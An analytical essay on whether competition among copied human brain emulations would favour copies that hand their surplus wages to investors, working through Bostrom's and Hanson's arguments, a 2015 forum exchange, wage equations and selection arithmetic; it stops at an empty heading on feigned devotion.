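# Would competition favour uploads that give away what they earn?

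## Copied workers and the dispute over selecting donors

A whole brain emulation, or upload, is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Neuroscientists already write software models of particular features of the brain, and an emulation would be the extreme case of that work. Carl Shulman, writing for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that such software could replace humans in almost any cognitive task, whether or not it has mental states. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Shulman cites an estimate that it might be feasible by mid-century, but that estimate comes from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom and is too old to rely on.

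Most writing on emulations is a thought experiment about what would follow if they existed. Some of it considers how copying would affect the character of the workforce. If some minds are copied more often than others, the population of workers will drift towards those minds' dispositions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that one such disposition might be a willingness to hand surplus income back to one's owner. At least one reader did not believe this, and in the short argument that followed, the two sides were partly arguing about different things.

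### Why copying changes a labour market

The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, described how someone might make an upload without understanding intelligence. Researchers would learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, well enough to predict how each unit changes as it interacts with its neighbours. They would then take a real brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run the whole model on a computer. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing why the program works.

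If a machine can easily read out an upload's state, it can also write that state into a second machine while the original keeps running. The copy starts with the original's memories and dispositions, then diverges as its experiences differ. All the copies descended from one scanned person make up a lineage.

Copying changes the supply of labour in two ways. First, somebody has to pay for a worker's training only once, however many copies follow. A human lawyer takes a couple of decades to raise and several more years to train, and the next one costs as much again, but a copy of a trained lawyer is already trained. This is why Hanson likens the economics of training uploads to those of software. Second, the number of workers no longer depends on how fast people have children. It can grow as fast as factories can build the hardware, as long as somebody will pay for it.

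Hanson imagines a contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more of her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She would keep her possessions, her spouse and her job, and the copy would start with none of these. She might agree if she thinks the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. If she expects it to earn well above the least that would make its life worth living, the copy could even borrow the price of its own brain and body. Even if only a few people reason like this, they will keep making copies until the wage for contract law falls close to the lowest that any one of them will accept. A large part of the profession may then consist of copies of a single person.

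Some obstacles would make the change slower and patchier than the lawyer's case implies, but they wouldn't remove the pressure. Hanson expects early uploads to do badly at jobs that need an ordinary body, so janitors would be safe for longer than programmers. He also notes that people learn most jobs by working alongside others, which takes time, and that a large family of near-identical copies might be short of ideas in trades that reward originality.

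### Selection when nobody is born

Selection in the biological sense requires minds that differ, copies that inherit the differences, and some minds being copied more than others, but it does not require birth. Emulations would differ at first because the people chosen for scanning differed, and later because the copies' values may shift with age or under extreme circumstances. Hanson also guesses that a member of a million-copy family would try hard to be different from the rest.

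Among humans this process is slow, and children pick up many of their values from people other than their parents. Hanson gives the example of the Hutterites, an American religious community that averaged nine children per family for a century and might eventually outgrow its neighbours. Copying removes both limits, because a new copy can work at once and starts with the values of its original.

Small differences in copying rates compound. A commenter under *Superintelligence 18*, a January 2015 post in a LessWrong forum reading group on Bostrom's book, imagines a world in which 99% of people make one copy a year and the other 1% do the same but make an extra copy once a decade. If no copy is ever switched off, the first group grows by a factor of 2 each year and the second by a factor of 2.1, so the second group outnumbers the first after about 94 years.

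Hanson describes two quite separate ways for a disposition to spread:

- **Investor-funded copying.** An outside owner or lender pays for new copies and decides whom to copy. Hanson expects such investors to seek out capable people with "extreme and pliable values", since those people would be the likeliest to repay their loans. He thinks that this foresight would make values change faster than blind evolution could.
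- **Self-funded copying.** A lineage buys new copies out of its own earnings, and nobody picks a winner. Hanson expects the lineages with the best long-run return on their money to outgrow the rest. Lineages too shy about copying would shrink as a share of the population, and those that copy themselves for the pleasure of it would swell for a while and then fall behind.

One participant in the reading group asked whether each lineage could be made responsible for supporting its own copies, and was told that a simple market economy does this by default. That may be true of the running costs, but it leaves open who pays to create a new copy, and an upload with no savings needs a lender.

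### Bostrom's suggestion

Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* covers "multipolar" futures, in which no single agent controls everything. The argument leading up to the passage on donors is Malthusian. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 17*, the reading group's post from the previous week, wages fall towards the price of whatever can substitute for a worker, and where new minds draw on a shared pool of resources, their number grows until resources run short.

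Under the heading "Voluntary slavery, casual death", Bostrom then discusses how the working minds in such a world might live. *Superintelligence 18* summarises the page in two claims: artificial minds might be much like slaves even if they are not literally slaves, and selection might produce minds that like this condition. Donating their income is one way minds could end up in this condition. Under slavery, the law lets an owner keep what a slave earns. Suppose the law instead forbids slavery and every emulation is free to spend its wages as it likes. An investor who can choose which minds exist could choose ones that will freely give the money back, so the investor would still end up with the income even though the worker had a legal right to it.

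Donation-eagerness here means a standing disposition to hand over surplus income without being bound to. Surplus income is the copy's wage minus the cost of running it. Repaying a loan doesn't count, because the copy owes that money, so an investor gains from donation-eagerness only what they could not have secured by contract. The copy may give from any motive, such as affection, duty or enjoyment of serving.

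### The exchange of January 2015

The commenter objected that selecting for people willing to donate everything to an employer seemed "fanciful and not very relevant". In a competitive economy with low wages, the commenter argued, the relevant question was whether people would agree to be copied on the understanding that the copies would earn little. If a large fraction would, an investor would not need to use much selection power to find them.

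The objector was probably Hanson, though this is an inference. He seems to have been taking part, since another commenter addresses a "Robin" nearby, and the point about copying on condition of low wages repeats the contract lawyer's decision.

Part of the objection is that requiring donors uses up selection power, leaving fewer candidates from whom to choose the most able. Suppose ten thousand people volunteer for scanning, and one in a thousand of them is donation-eager. An investor who insists on donors has to choose the best lawyer among ten people instead of the best among ten thousand. Every rare trait the investor requires lowers the ability they can expect from the best remaining candidate. Requiring a common trait, which willingness to be copied into a low-wage job might be, lowers it very little. The size of the pool also matters. Hanson's 1994 essay allows for a future in which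 copies of the first few dozen uploads fill almost every kind of job, and a few dozen people might not include any donors.

Another commenter replied that, given a reasonably large initial population, an investor could find people who would consent to being copied with minimal or no assurances about what happens to the copy, such as egoists who do not identify with their copies. The commenter thought there were probably many such egoists today. In the resulting low-wage world, the commenter argued, an investor could also find people who would consent to extensive modification of their minds if the alternative was starvation, in return for little more than a promise that they would not be left in abject pain. The commenter therefore asked why selection for eagerness to donate should be called fanciful.

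The answer was a single line: with wages near subsistence there is not much to donate, so there is no need to bother.

I don't think this is a quick win for the objector, because the reply and the rejoinder barely address each other. The reply makes a decent case that consent to being copied would be cheap to obtain. It makes a much weaker case that donors would be, since a person can agree to be copied without the copy giving away its wages, and the copy of an egoist is presumably an egoist too. The step about modification could close that gap, but an investor who rewrites a mind to make it generous is no longer searching for generous people. In 1994, Hanson considered crude ways of modifying minds, including the equivalent of drugs and even torture, with the chance to rerun each attempt from an identical starting point. He did not advocate them, and he suspected that ordinary human values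 were varied enough to make them unnecessary.

The rejoinder's objection concerns the reward for finding donors, not the supply of them. This is a stronger objection than the word "fanciful", and it depends entirely on the gap between the wage and the running cost. If a copy earns 100 and costs 99 to run, even the most generous worker is worth only 1 more to its owner than a worker who gives nothing, and a slight edge in ability would outweigh that. If the copy costs 50 to run, generosity is worth up to 50, and an investor might give up a good deal of ability to get it.

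If the objector was Hanson, his disagreement with Bostrom is also narrower than it looks, because both describe investors who choose minds for their character. Hanson's investors look for people with unusual values who find life worth living when it is hard, while Bostrom's look for people who will give away what they earn. The two disagree about which trait repays the cost of searching for it.

### Who receives the gift

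In the same discussion claynaff, another member of the reading group, objected on biological grounds. Claynaff argued that an emulation inherits the evolved traits of a human brain, including powerful mechanisms against anything as absurd as donating one's labour to an employer. Claynaff allowed that some kinds of altruism survive natural selection: helping kin, giving for status, and doing favours in the expectation of a return. But altruism at the expense of one's own genetic interests, claynaff argued, stays rare and limits itself, and would do so even in an artificial Darwinian setting.

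This is plausible as a claim about who volunteers for scanning, and it supports the worry about selection power. It is much weaker as a claim about what happens afterwards, because genes no longer decide who multiplies. A farmer breeds from the cow that gives the most milk, even though the milk doesn't benefit her calves. Similarly, if an investor copies the workers who hand over the most money, a mind gets copied by handing over money.

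A commenter replying to claynaff made a version of this point and added another. The employer might be the worker's own upload clan, in which case the donation is close to helping kin. And even if employers traded workers among themselves, they would select strongly for the trait because it would be so valuable in an employee. The commenter reached a different conclusion by changing first who receives the gift and then who does the selecting.

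It therefore matters who receives the earnings. A copy can give to its owner, meaning whoever paid for it and holds a financial claim on it. It can give to fellow copies in its lineage. The extreme case is Shulman's superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Or it can give to outsiders, such as a charity or a stranger.

Suppose, for illustration, that each copy earns a surplus of 10 a year and a new copy costs 100. A self-funded lineage that spends its whole surplus on new copies grows by 10% a year, and after fifty years it has about 117 copies for each one it started with. A lineage that gives half its surplus to outsiders grows by 5% a year and has about 11. If it gives that half to fellow copies who spend it on further copying, the money stays in the lineage, which again ends up with about 117.

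Now suppose an investor pays for the copies through loans that entitle the investor to 5 of each copy's surplus of 10. A worker who voluntarily gives the investor the other 5 raises the return from 5% to 10%, so the investor will want to copy that worker again before any other. A worker who gives that 5 to charity is worth the same to the investor as one who spends it on better virtual housing.

The table sets out the results on the simplest assumptions: the workers are equally able, and giving does not affect how well they work.

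| Who receives the surplus | An investor chooses whom to copy | A lineage pays for its own copies |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Favoured, if the surplus is large enough to repay the search for donors | Disfavoured, unless the owner spends the gift on more copies of the donor |
| Fellow copies | Neutral, or favoured where copies cover one another's debts | Neutral or better, if the recipients invest the money at least as well as the giver would |
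| Outsiders | Neutral | Disfavoured against rivals who reinvest |

The entry about debts is based on Hanson's suggestion that investors might lend to a copy family as a whole. A family whose members bail each other out would then be a safer borrower.

A disposition is "favoured" here if its share of the running copies rises, which depends on the donor's rivals as well as on the donor. An egoist rival need not reinvest the whole surplus, because caring only for one's own life does not imply thrift. An egoist who spends half the surplus on comforts that do nothing for their work grows at 5% a year, as fast as an altruist who gives half of it to strangers.

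## What a copied worker has left to give

The reply that there would be "not much to donate" assumes that competition will push a copied worker's wage down until it barely covers the cost of running the copy. Hanson argued for such a fall in his 1994 essay and later in a set of growth equations. In both, the wage stops somewhat above running cost, because whoever pays to create a copy wants the money back with a return. Whether a generous copy is worth anything to an investor depends on how large that margin is and who has a right to it.

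### How the wage falls

In the 1994 essay, the contract lawyer's wage starts far above the cost of running a copy of her, so a lender will pay for one. Each extra lawyer pushes the wage down slightly. Copying stops when the next copy would not earn enough to cover its costs and the minimum income its original insists on.

Trades that no upload is trained in have no lasting protection. Hanson expects people to create copies to learn a trade whenever its wage covers an upload's minimum income plus the cost of learning, as long as somebody will lend the money. Expensive scanning or a shortage of volunteers would slow this but not stop it.

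Hanson describes two points at which wages could stop falling. One is where almost no capable upload thinks copies are worth making at the going wage. Suppose a copy costs 1.00 per period to run and every capable upload refuses to let its copies live on less than 1.30. The wage then stays at 1.30. But the refusal must be close to unanimous, since one capable person who would accept 1.15 can fill the profession with copies. Hanson thinks typical values today would hold wages above subsistence, but that selection among copies would soon change which values are typical.

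The other is a limit of subsistence, where a poorer life would make the copy too unproductive to afford even that life. So the running cost includes not only electricity but also any rest, company or pleasant virtual scenery that pays for itself in better work. Hanson expects competition to remove only the "frills" that don't. A copy that gave away the money for these comforts would soon earn less, so that money isn't really available to donate.

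### The same fall in a growth model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, later wrote the process down formally. His simplest model has the production equation

Y = A·Lᵅ·Kᵝ·Mᵞ

where Y is output, A the general level of technology, L labour, M ordinary computers and K all other capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Labour is the sum of human workers and machine workers, and the model treats the two as interchangeable. An investor can buy a machine at price P and use it either as an ordinary computer or as a worker.

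While machines are expensive, a worker's wage is lower than what the same machine would earn as an ordinary computer. Nobody builds machine workers, and human wages rise with output per person. As P falls, machine workers eventually become worth buying. Investors then move money between the two uses until both pay equally well, which fixes the wage at

wage = (r + g) × P

where r is the return investors require and g is the rate at which machine prices are falling. The g is there because a machine bought today will be worth less next year, and its owner has to recover the loss. If prices halve every two years, g is about 35% a year. With r at 5%, say, a machine worker has to bring in about 40% of its purchase price each year, and only an eighth of that is a return on the investment. If the worker rents its hardware instead, the whole amount goes into its running cost and the hardware's owner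 collects the return.

As P keeps falling, the wage falls with it, but total output rises. With what Hanson calls conservative parameters, world output grows by 4.3% a year without machine workers and by 45% with them. Workers can therefore be very poor while owners are very rich, and a human who owns a constant fraction of the capital can get richer while wages collapse.

### What the forecast assumes

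Three assumptions do most of the work.

The first is free entry, meaning that anyone with the money can pay for another copy. Hanson's 1994 version requires lenders and enough willing uploads that they cannot conspire to keep their wages up. The growth model goes further by assuming that investors can get new machines instantly and that the machines never wear out.

The second is that copies are close substitutes for the workers they compete with. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) model how such substitution could affect wages, dividing human work into tasks of differing complexity. If there are always enough very complex tasks that machines cannot yet do, human wages may rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse, and they may start falling before then if automation proceeds faster than capital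 accumulates.

This is a serious doubt about forecasts for biological workers, but it does little to improve the outlook for copied workers, because a lawyer's copies can do the same complex tasks she can. The exception is work for which customers want a biological human. Hanson considers such jobs in a variation on his model, in which human wages keep rising with output, but copies would not earn that premium.

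The third assumption is weak regulation. Bostrom's wage forecast, as *Superintelligence 17* summarises it, assumes that substitutes for human labour are cheap and arrive quickly, that regulation is light, and that the law strongly protects property. A government that capped the number of copies, or set a minimum wage for them, could keep the wage well above the cost of running a copy.

Unlike a shortage of workers, a shortage of hardware leaves a copy with no more to give away than before. In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) finds that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to reproduce human work, meaning what that computing power could earn in its best other use. If computing power is scarce, a copy costs more to run. Its wage may be high, but the money goes on renting computing power.

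### The return on creating a copy

Suppose an investor pays k to create a copy, and can collect everything the copy earns beyond its running cost c. With a wage of w, the investor receives w − c each period. To do as well as the same money would do elsewhere, that has to be at least r × k. If it is more, creating copies is a better investment than the alternatives, so people create them and the wage drops. If it is less, nobody creates new ones. For copies that run indefinitely, the wage settles at

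w = c + rk

In an invented example, running a copy costs 1.00 per period, creating one costs 2.00, and the required return is 5% per period. The wage settles at 1.00 + 0.05 × 2.00 = 1.10. A copy that gave away its whole surplus would give 0.10, about 9% of its wage.

The surplus can shrink further for a time. If investors overestimate demand and create too many copies, the wage can drop below 1.10, because the 2.00 has already been spent and an existing copy is worth running at any wage above 1.00.

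Nobody knows what k would be, and the answer depends heavily on it. A review of *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson's book about emulations, asks whether his near-subsistence wages are 50% or 1% above subsistence, and thinks he is hinting at 50%. With the same running cost and required return, a 50% margin requires a creation cost of 10.00 and makes a third of the wage surplus, while a 1% margin requires a creation cost of 0.20 and makes about 1% of the wage surplus.

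Heavy copying pushes towards the smaller figure. Hanson told Gizmodo that competition would bring an emulation's pay down to the cost of renting and powering its hardware, plus an equal share of the cost of training the original and a premium large enough to keep at least two good candidates competing for the work. Suppose it costs 100,000 to scan and train one person, and further copies cost nothing to make. Each copy's share is then 2.00 if there are 50,000 copies but 0.10 if there are a million, which brings the surplus to half a percent of the wage. A reader commenting on Hanson's post *The Future of Slavery* similarly described what a copy earns above its keep as interest on the cost of copying, and expected it to be tiny compared with the cost of electricity and chips.

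For the most heavily copied workers, then, the rejoinder looks roughly right about shares of the wage. It would be exactly right only if creating copies were free or investors wanted no return.

The example also depends on the copy running forever. According to the summary on the website for *The Age of Em*, most emulations are temporary copies that are deleted after a short task. A copy that runs for only ten periods has to earn back the 2.00 plus a return on it, which takes about 0.26 per period. The wage then has to be 1.26, and about a fifth of it is surplus. Most of that surplus repays the creation cost, so the investor is no better off than before. A copy that lasts an afternoon could not repay 2.00 at any plausible wage, so very short-lived copies make sense only if the cost of the original is spread over very many of them.

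### Where the surplus is larger

A worker with a scarce skill is the obvious example of someone who would have something left to give, but copying makes it harder to keep a skill scarce. Today a rare surgical skill stays rare for as long as it takes to train more surgeons. If the surgeon is an upload, anyone entitled to copy her can end the shortage as fast as they can get hardware. Her skill keeps its price only if somebody limits the number of copies.

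Her lineage might do this itself. Hanson suggests that some copy families would decide centrally how many copies to make, so that no member could make more on its own. If the surgeon's family can hold the wage at 1.50, each copy has a surplus of 0.50, a third of its wage. Of this, 0.10 pays for creating the copy and 0.40 comes from restricting supply. A second family of equally good surgeons could break the arrangement, as could any of the family's own members who would rather work for 1.40 than not work.

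Alternatively, somebody may hold the rights to the saved state from which new copies start and charge a licence fee for each copy, as a software company does for a program. This fee may be the only way to recover the cost of training. Once a mind has been trained, making another copy costs very little, and unrestricted competition would push the wage down to the cost of running that copy, so whoever paid for the training would lose money. Hanson expects piracy to be a big problem for uploads, as it is for software. Pirates would collect the surplus on stolen copies without paying for the training, and he imagines them torturing the copies to make them work.

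The surplus is probably largest before wages fall. If the wage is still 5.00 when the first copies start work, each has a surplus of 4.00, or 80% of its wage, and repays its creation cost in half a period. How long this would last is hard to say. Hanson's essay gives reasons for delay, such as the need to build hardware and to learn jobs from co-workers, but his growth model assumes most of them away. One rough estimate comes from a version of the model with many types of job, in which machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years. This assumes that computer prices halve every two years, output per human grows by 22% a year, and the human advantage over machines is three times as great in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th.

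Four years may be long enough to matter. The small, fast uploads in the 1994 essay run about 260 times faster than ordinary people, so they would experience four years as roughly a thousand. Also, if copies of the first few dozen uploads eventually fill most jobs, investors will have picked those few dozen while there was still plenty to donate.

Regulation could keep the surplus large for much longer, but a large surplus also gives people a reason to steal copies. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson imagines emulations that cost $10 a year to create in a market where wages are $100. That leaves $90 that a generous copy could give away or a thief could take. Hanson expects many people to make hidden copies and force them to work, and argues that letting wages fall would protect emulations more robustly than trying to inspect every object that might contain a computer.

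### Who is entitled to the surplus

If an investor owns the worker, the surplus belongs to the investor and the worker has no income to donate. The economist Caplan (2016) thinks most emulations would effectively be in this position, because people would not regard them as human and so the law would not protect them. Their creators could choose docile brains to copy. Employers could also test a few dozen copies to learn what a mind is capable of, then threaten the other copies with pain if they fell short of that.

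Caplan was answering Hanson's *The Future of Slavery*, which argued that the first emulations would be high-earning volunteers in a world that forbids slavery. It also argued that control by threats works badly in complex jobs, where motivation matters. Peter McCluskey added, in a comment on Caplan's post, that a human owner who checks on fast emulations once a day would be checking only once every three or four years of their time.

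Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) gives a way to weigh these costs against the surplus. A profit-seeking owner will free a slave only if a free worker's extra output is greater than the extra pay. At a wage of 1.10 and a running cost of 1.00, the extra pay is 0.10, so ownership stops being worthwhile once coercion cuts output by more than about 9%. At a wage of 5.00, the threshold is 80%. The incentive to own workers is therefore strongest when wages are far above running costs, which is also when free workers have the most to give.

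Domar used this reasoning to explain why Russian landowners tied peasants to their estates in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when land was plentiful and labour scarce. He also used it to explain why owning people becomes "pointless" once population growth has driven wages down to subsistence. He acknowledged that serfdom did not return to England after the Black Death, although labour had become scarce, and he had to explain this by politics. A large surplus gives people a motive to enslave workers, but whether they can do so depends on the government.

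Emulations differ from Domar's peasants in that someone paid to create them. When wages were low, Domar's landowners lost little by letting free workers keep the small amount they earned above subsistence. An investor who has paid 2.00 to create a copy would lose the whole return on that investment by letting the copy keep 0.10.

An investor can secure that return without owning the copy, by lending the 2.00 at 5% and leaving the copy free to choose its job and home. The original can also agree, before copying, that each copy will pay a licence fee or a percentage of its income. In his growth paper, Hanson names only two ways for funders of machine workers to recover their money, debts and direct ownership, and in *The Future of Slavery* he concludes that "Debt should be good enough." Loans and fee agreements both need a legal system that holds a copy to what its original signed. Hanson's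 1994 essay adds that the law would have to let lenders protect themselves, for example by refusing to lend to anyone whose fellow copy had deliberately defaulted.

In the competitive case, the worker pays interest of 0.10 per period on the loan, which is the entire surplus. The rejoinder is right that this worker has nothing left to give, but that is because a lender has already taken the surplus as interest.

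Now suppose the copied worker is free and owes no debt. An investor who pays 2.00 for the copy earns 5% if it hands over its 0.10 every period, but loses the 2.00 if it keeps the money. Greater ability doesn't help the investor if the copy gives nothing, because the copy just keeps a higher wage. So the investor would pay for the copy only if they expected the gift, even though it is small compared with the wage.

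The share of their surplus that copies give away also affects the wage. If copies give a fraction d, investors will pay for them only while the wage is at least c + rk/d. Investors will therefore fund copies that give everything until the wage falls to 1.10, but will stop at 1.20 if copies give half. If no copy gives anything, outside investors create none, and the wage depends on how many copies the lineages themselves fund.

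The table uses the same costs as before. It shows what an investor receives per period without any gift, and the most a gift could add. The wage of 1.50 represents a market in which somebody is restricting supply.

| The investor's claim | Received at a wage of 1.10 | Most a gift could add | Received at a wage of 1.50 | Most a gift could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the worker | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
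| Loan of 2.00 at 5% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| The same loan, plus a licence fee for the rest | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| No enforceable claim | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |

A voluntary gift matters to the investor only if the copy has money left after meeting enforceable claims. An investor who expects a large surplus would normally write a larger claim into the terms. Gifts still have a small advantage where claims are costly to enforce. If monitoring and chasing a borrower costs a lender 0.03 per period, a copy that reliably pays without being chased is worth 0.03 more per period.

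The advantage is much larger where the law forbids the claim. Suppose a country bans both slavery and lifelong debt, and every loan to a copy must end after ten periods. At 5% interest, an ordinary copy must pay 0.26 per period to repay the 2.00 in time, so investors will not fund such copies unless the wage is at least about 1.26. After the tenth period, the copy owes nothing and can spend that 0.26 per period as it likes. Its payments are worth 2.00 to the investor when the copy is made. If a donation-eager copy earning the same wage kept paying the same amount forever, its payments would be worth about 5.18.

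## When investors choose whom to copy

An investor with no enforceable claim on a free worker depends entirely on what the worker chooses to give back. If the copy cost k to create and gives the investor a fraction d of its surplus, the investor's return per period is

return = d(w − c) / k

With the same invented figures as before (a wage of 1.10, a running cost of 1.00 and a creation cost of 2.00), a full donor returns 5%, a half donor 2.5% and a non-donor nothing.

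### How a gift multiplies the giver

Suppose an investor starts one lineage each from a full donor, a half donor and a non-donor, and spends whatever each lineage hands over on more copies of the same person. After a hundred periods, the full donor's lineage has grown about 130-fold and the half donor's about 12-fold, while the non-donor's hasn't grown at all. This happens even if the donors don't want more copies of themselves.

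In practice, investors could bring in money from elsewhere, so they wouldn't wait for gifts to accumulate. They would stop creating half donors once the wage fell to 1.20, and full donors once it fell to 1.10. At a wage of 1.10, even a worker who gives away 90% of its surplus returns only 4.5%, too little to attract new money. Existing half donors can keep working because they earn more than they cost to run, but no outsider will pay to replace them.

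Competition favours uploads that give away their earnings only if the money goes to someone who will fund more copies of them. An upload devoted to one person is a risky investment, because that person may die or want to sell, and the upload may not be as devoted to the next owner. Investors might therefore prefer uploads devoted to something that outlasts its members, such as a firm or a church.

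### How much ability is generosity worth?

Suppose the donor is 5% less productive than an ordinary worker, so employers pay it 1.045 instead of 1.10. Its running cost is still 1.00, so its surplus falls to 0.045 and the investor's return falls by more than half, to 2.25%. If the donor were about 9% less productive, it would have no surplus.

For an investor, a donor's 2.25% return is better than the zero return from an ordinary worker with no contract, but worse than the 5% from an ordinary worker who must hand over the whole surplus under a contract. If collecting under that contract costs 0.03 per period, the ordinary worker returns 3.5%, and a donor can match that only if it is no more than 2.7% less productive than the ordinary worker.

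Higher wages make investors more willing to accept a less productive donor. At a wage of 5.00, a donor who is 5% less productive than an ordinary worker hands over 3.75 per period, while the ordinary worker has a surplus of 4.00. The donor is then the better investment if the ordinary worker can evade more than about 6% of what its contract requires.

A donor's motive could also affect their output. Someone who gives because they want the investor to be rich has a reason to work hard, and a bonus will encourage them because the investor ends up with it. That reason is missing if they give because money means nothing to them. An investor would therefore want the first kind of donor, which narrows the search further.

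### The best of a smaller pool

How much ability an investor gives up by insisting on donors depends on how rare donors are. Suppose that skill follows a normal distribution, that it is independent of generosity, and that the investor can choose from N people, of whom a fraction p have the required disposition. A reasonable measure of the best candidate is the level z, in standard deviations above the mean, that one candidate exceeds on average:

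N × p × (1 − Φ(z)) = 1

Here Φ(z) is the share of people who fall below z. With 8 billion people and no requirement, z is 6.33. If one person in ten has the disposition, it is 5.96, and if one in ten thousand has it, 4.71. (The average score of the single best candidate is about 0.1 higher in each case, which barely changes the gaps.)

The last column of the table gives the level that a thousand candidates exceed. It matters because *The Age of Em* predicts that most wages will go to the thousand most productive lineages, whose members Hanson thinks will be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

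| Share of people with the disposition | Candidates among 8 billion | Best candidate | Thousandth-best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8 billion | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| 1 in 2 | 4 billion | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 80,000 | 100,000 | 4.3 | 2.3 |

Investors who require a common disposition can still find candidates almost as good. If half of humanity would agree to be copied into low-wage work, requiring that willingness makes the best available candidate only 0.1 standard deviations worse. Requiring a disposition found in one person in ten thousand makes the best candidate 1.6 standard deviations worse, and the thousandth-best 2.1.

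Nobody knows how much extra output a standard deviation is worth so far above the mean. At a wage of 1.10, a donor that produces 9% less than the best worker can't cover its own running cost. If one person in ten thousand has the disposition to donate, a donor would fall that far short if each standard deviation were worth more than about 5.6% of the best worker's output. The threshold rises to about 25% if one person in ten has the disposition.

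Both assumptions behind the table are poorly supported. Nobody has checked that skill follows a normal curve six standard deviations out. If the number of people above a given level of output instead fell with the cube of that level, the best worker in a pool one-tenth the size would produce less than half as much as the best in the full pool. In a pool one ten-thousandth the size, the best would produce about a twentieth as much, and searching for donors would be hopeless.

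The result also depends, though less strongly, on whether willingness to donate is independent of skill. Suppose donors are the most extreme one in ten thousand on some normally distributed trait. If that trait has a correlation of 0.1 with skill, the best donor's skill rises from 4.7 to about 5.1 standard deviations above the mean, and if the correlation is −0.1, it falls to about 4.3. Hanson expects the most productive emulations to be conscientious, agreeable and religious as well as smart, which suggests the correlation may be positive, but nobody has measured it.

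The table also assumes that an investor can choose among everyone alive, but the first emulations would probably come from a small group of volunteers. With a thousand volunteers, if one person in ten is disposed to donate, choosing only among donors lowers the best candidate's score from 3.1 to 2.3, about twice the loss in the full population. If only one person in ten thousand is disposed to donate, there is about a 90% chance that the group contains no donors.

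### How rare are donors?

There is no survey of whether people think a copy of them would give its wages to whoever paid for the copy. The closest data may be on people who give a kidney to a stranger. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* reports 473 such donors in the United States in 2021, or roughly one American in 700,000. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a paper about vegetarian children that discusses these donors for comparison, cites an estimate of about 4,000 in the United States and more than 1,000 in the United Kingdom between 2001 and 2022. The American total is about one person in 80,000, the basis for the table's last row.

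The psychology paper *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations of real-world extraordinary altruists* compares a broader group, 347 people who had taken serious risks or made serious sacrifices for others, with a control group. An act qualifies as extraordinary only if fewer than 0.00005% of Americans do it in a year. The paper's annual rate for heroic rescuers is 0.00000024%, which works out at less than one American a year, so the kidney counts are safer to use than these percentages.

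Even so, kidney donation is a poor proxy, because it is a single act that involves surgery, whereas a donor copy would keep giving up money for as long as it ran. The recipients also differ. In the year to March 2024, 907 living people in the United Kingdom gave a kidney, and *Alternate Choice Organ Counselling in Altruistic Non‐Directed Solid Organ Donation* reports that only 48 of them gave it to an unspecified stranger. *Attitudes towards living organ donation* notes that people are generally more open to donating to someone they know. So an investor whom the worker already loves, such as a parent or spouse, could choose from far more donors than the shareholders of an unfamiliar company could.

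These figures mostly support the objector in the 2015 exchange. Willingness to be copied at low wages could be fairly uncommon, and investors could still select for it without losing much ability. Rarity alone would not stop donors from spreading either, since copies of one person can fill a whole profession, as Hanson argues about slaves in *The Future of Slavery*. But that person must be able enough to compete, and if donors are as rare as people who give kidneys to strangers, the best donor is about two standard deviations less able than the best worker.

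### Turning the best worker into a donor

An investor could avoid this loss by starting with the best worker and modifying that worker to be generous. The 2015 commenter who defended Bostrom's suggestion imagined people consenting to extensive modification. Modification is a better reply to the objection about selection power than the number of willing volunteers, because the investor no longer has to trade ability for generosity.

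Modifying the best worker is cheaper than copying a natural donor when the lineage is large. A natural donor who is 5% less productive costs the investor 0.055 per copy per period in lost output. Suppose that finding a way to make the best worker generous costs 1,000,000 once. At 5% interest, that is 50,000 per period, or 0.05 per copy for a million copies and 0.005 per copy for ten million. Even if the change made the worker 1% less productive, the total cost per copy in the larger lineage would be only about 0.016 per period.

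A commenter under Hanson's post *Alexander on Age of Em* suggests that researchers might make money from this by licensing a modified emulation for 5% of its wages. The commenter argues that this would be lucrative because a slightly better worker can take over a whole industry. The commenter was thinking of more efficient minds, such as one that needs 10% less processing power. If that cut the whole running cost by 10%, the surplus at a wage of 1.10 would double to 0.20. An investor with a contract to collect that surplus would gain more from the more efficient mind than from a generous one. Without a contract, the investor would gain nothing from the efficient mind unless somebody also made it generous.

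*The Age of Em* assumes about a thousand useful tweaks to emulated minds. According to a review of the book, Hanson thinks these could produce moderate enhancements, at most doubling IQ, before returns diminish. He doesn't expect anyone to redesign emulated brains drastically, because they would be too hard to understand. The blogger Scott Alexander expects much larger changes. In passages that Hanson quotes, Alexander predicts that drugs and other tweaks would produce workers who never want to think about anything except the task in front of them.

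Hanson replies that many apparent distractions are useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and people who attend to relationships and office politics often do better than those who attend only to the task. Self-interest may be useful too. A salesperson who gives all their earnings to the investor still has to drive a hard bargain with customers, so the modification would have to make them generous to the investor and no one else.

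Training might work without anyone understanding the brain. *The Age of Em* points out that employers would want trainees to vary widely, since they can copy the best one and discard the rest. An investor could give a thousand copies of the most able worker different mentors and experiences, and keep whichever became most devoted. If training took 20 periods at a running cost of 1.00 per copy per period, the experiment would cost 20,000 to run, or 0.02 for each of a million eventual copies. But any or all of the thousand might fail to become donors, because they all begin with the same adult character.

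For very short jobs, a passing mood might be enough to make a worker give away what she earns, because a copy that runs for a day has little time to change its mind. An investor could save the worker's state when the worker felt unusually grateful and start every copy from that state.

### Feigned devotion

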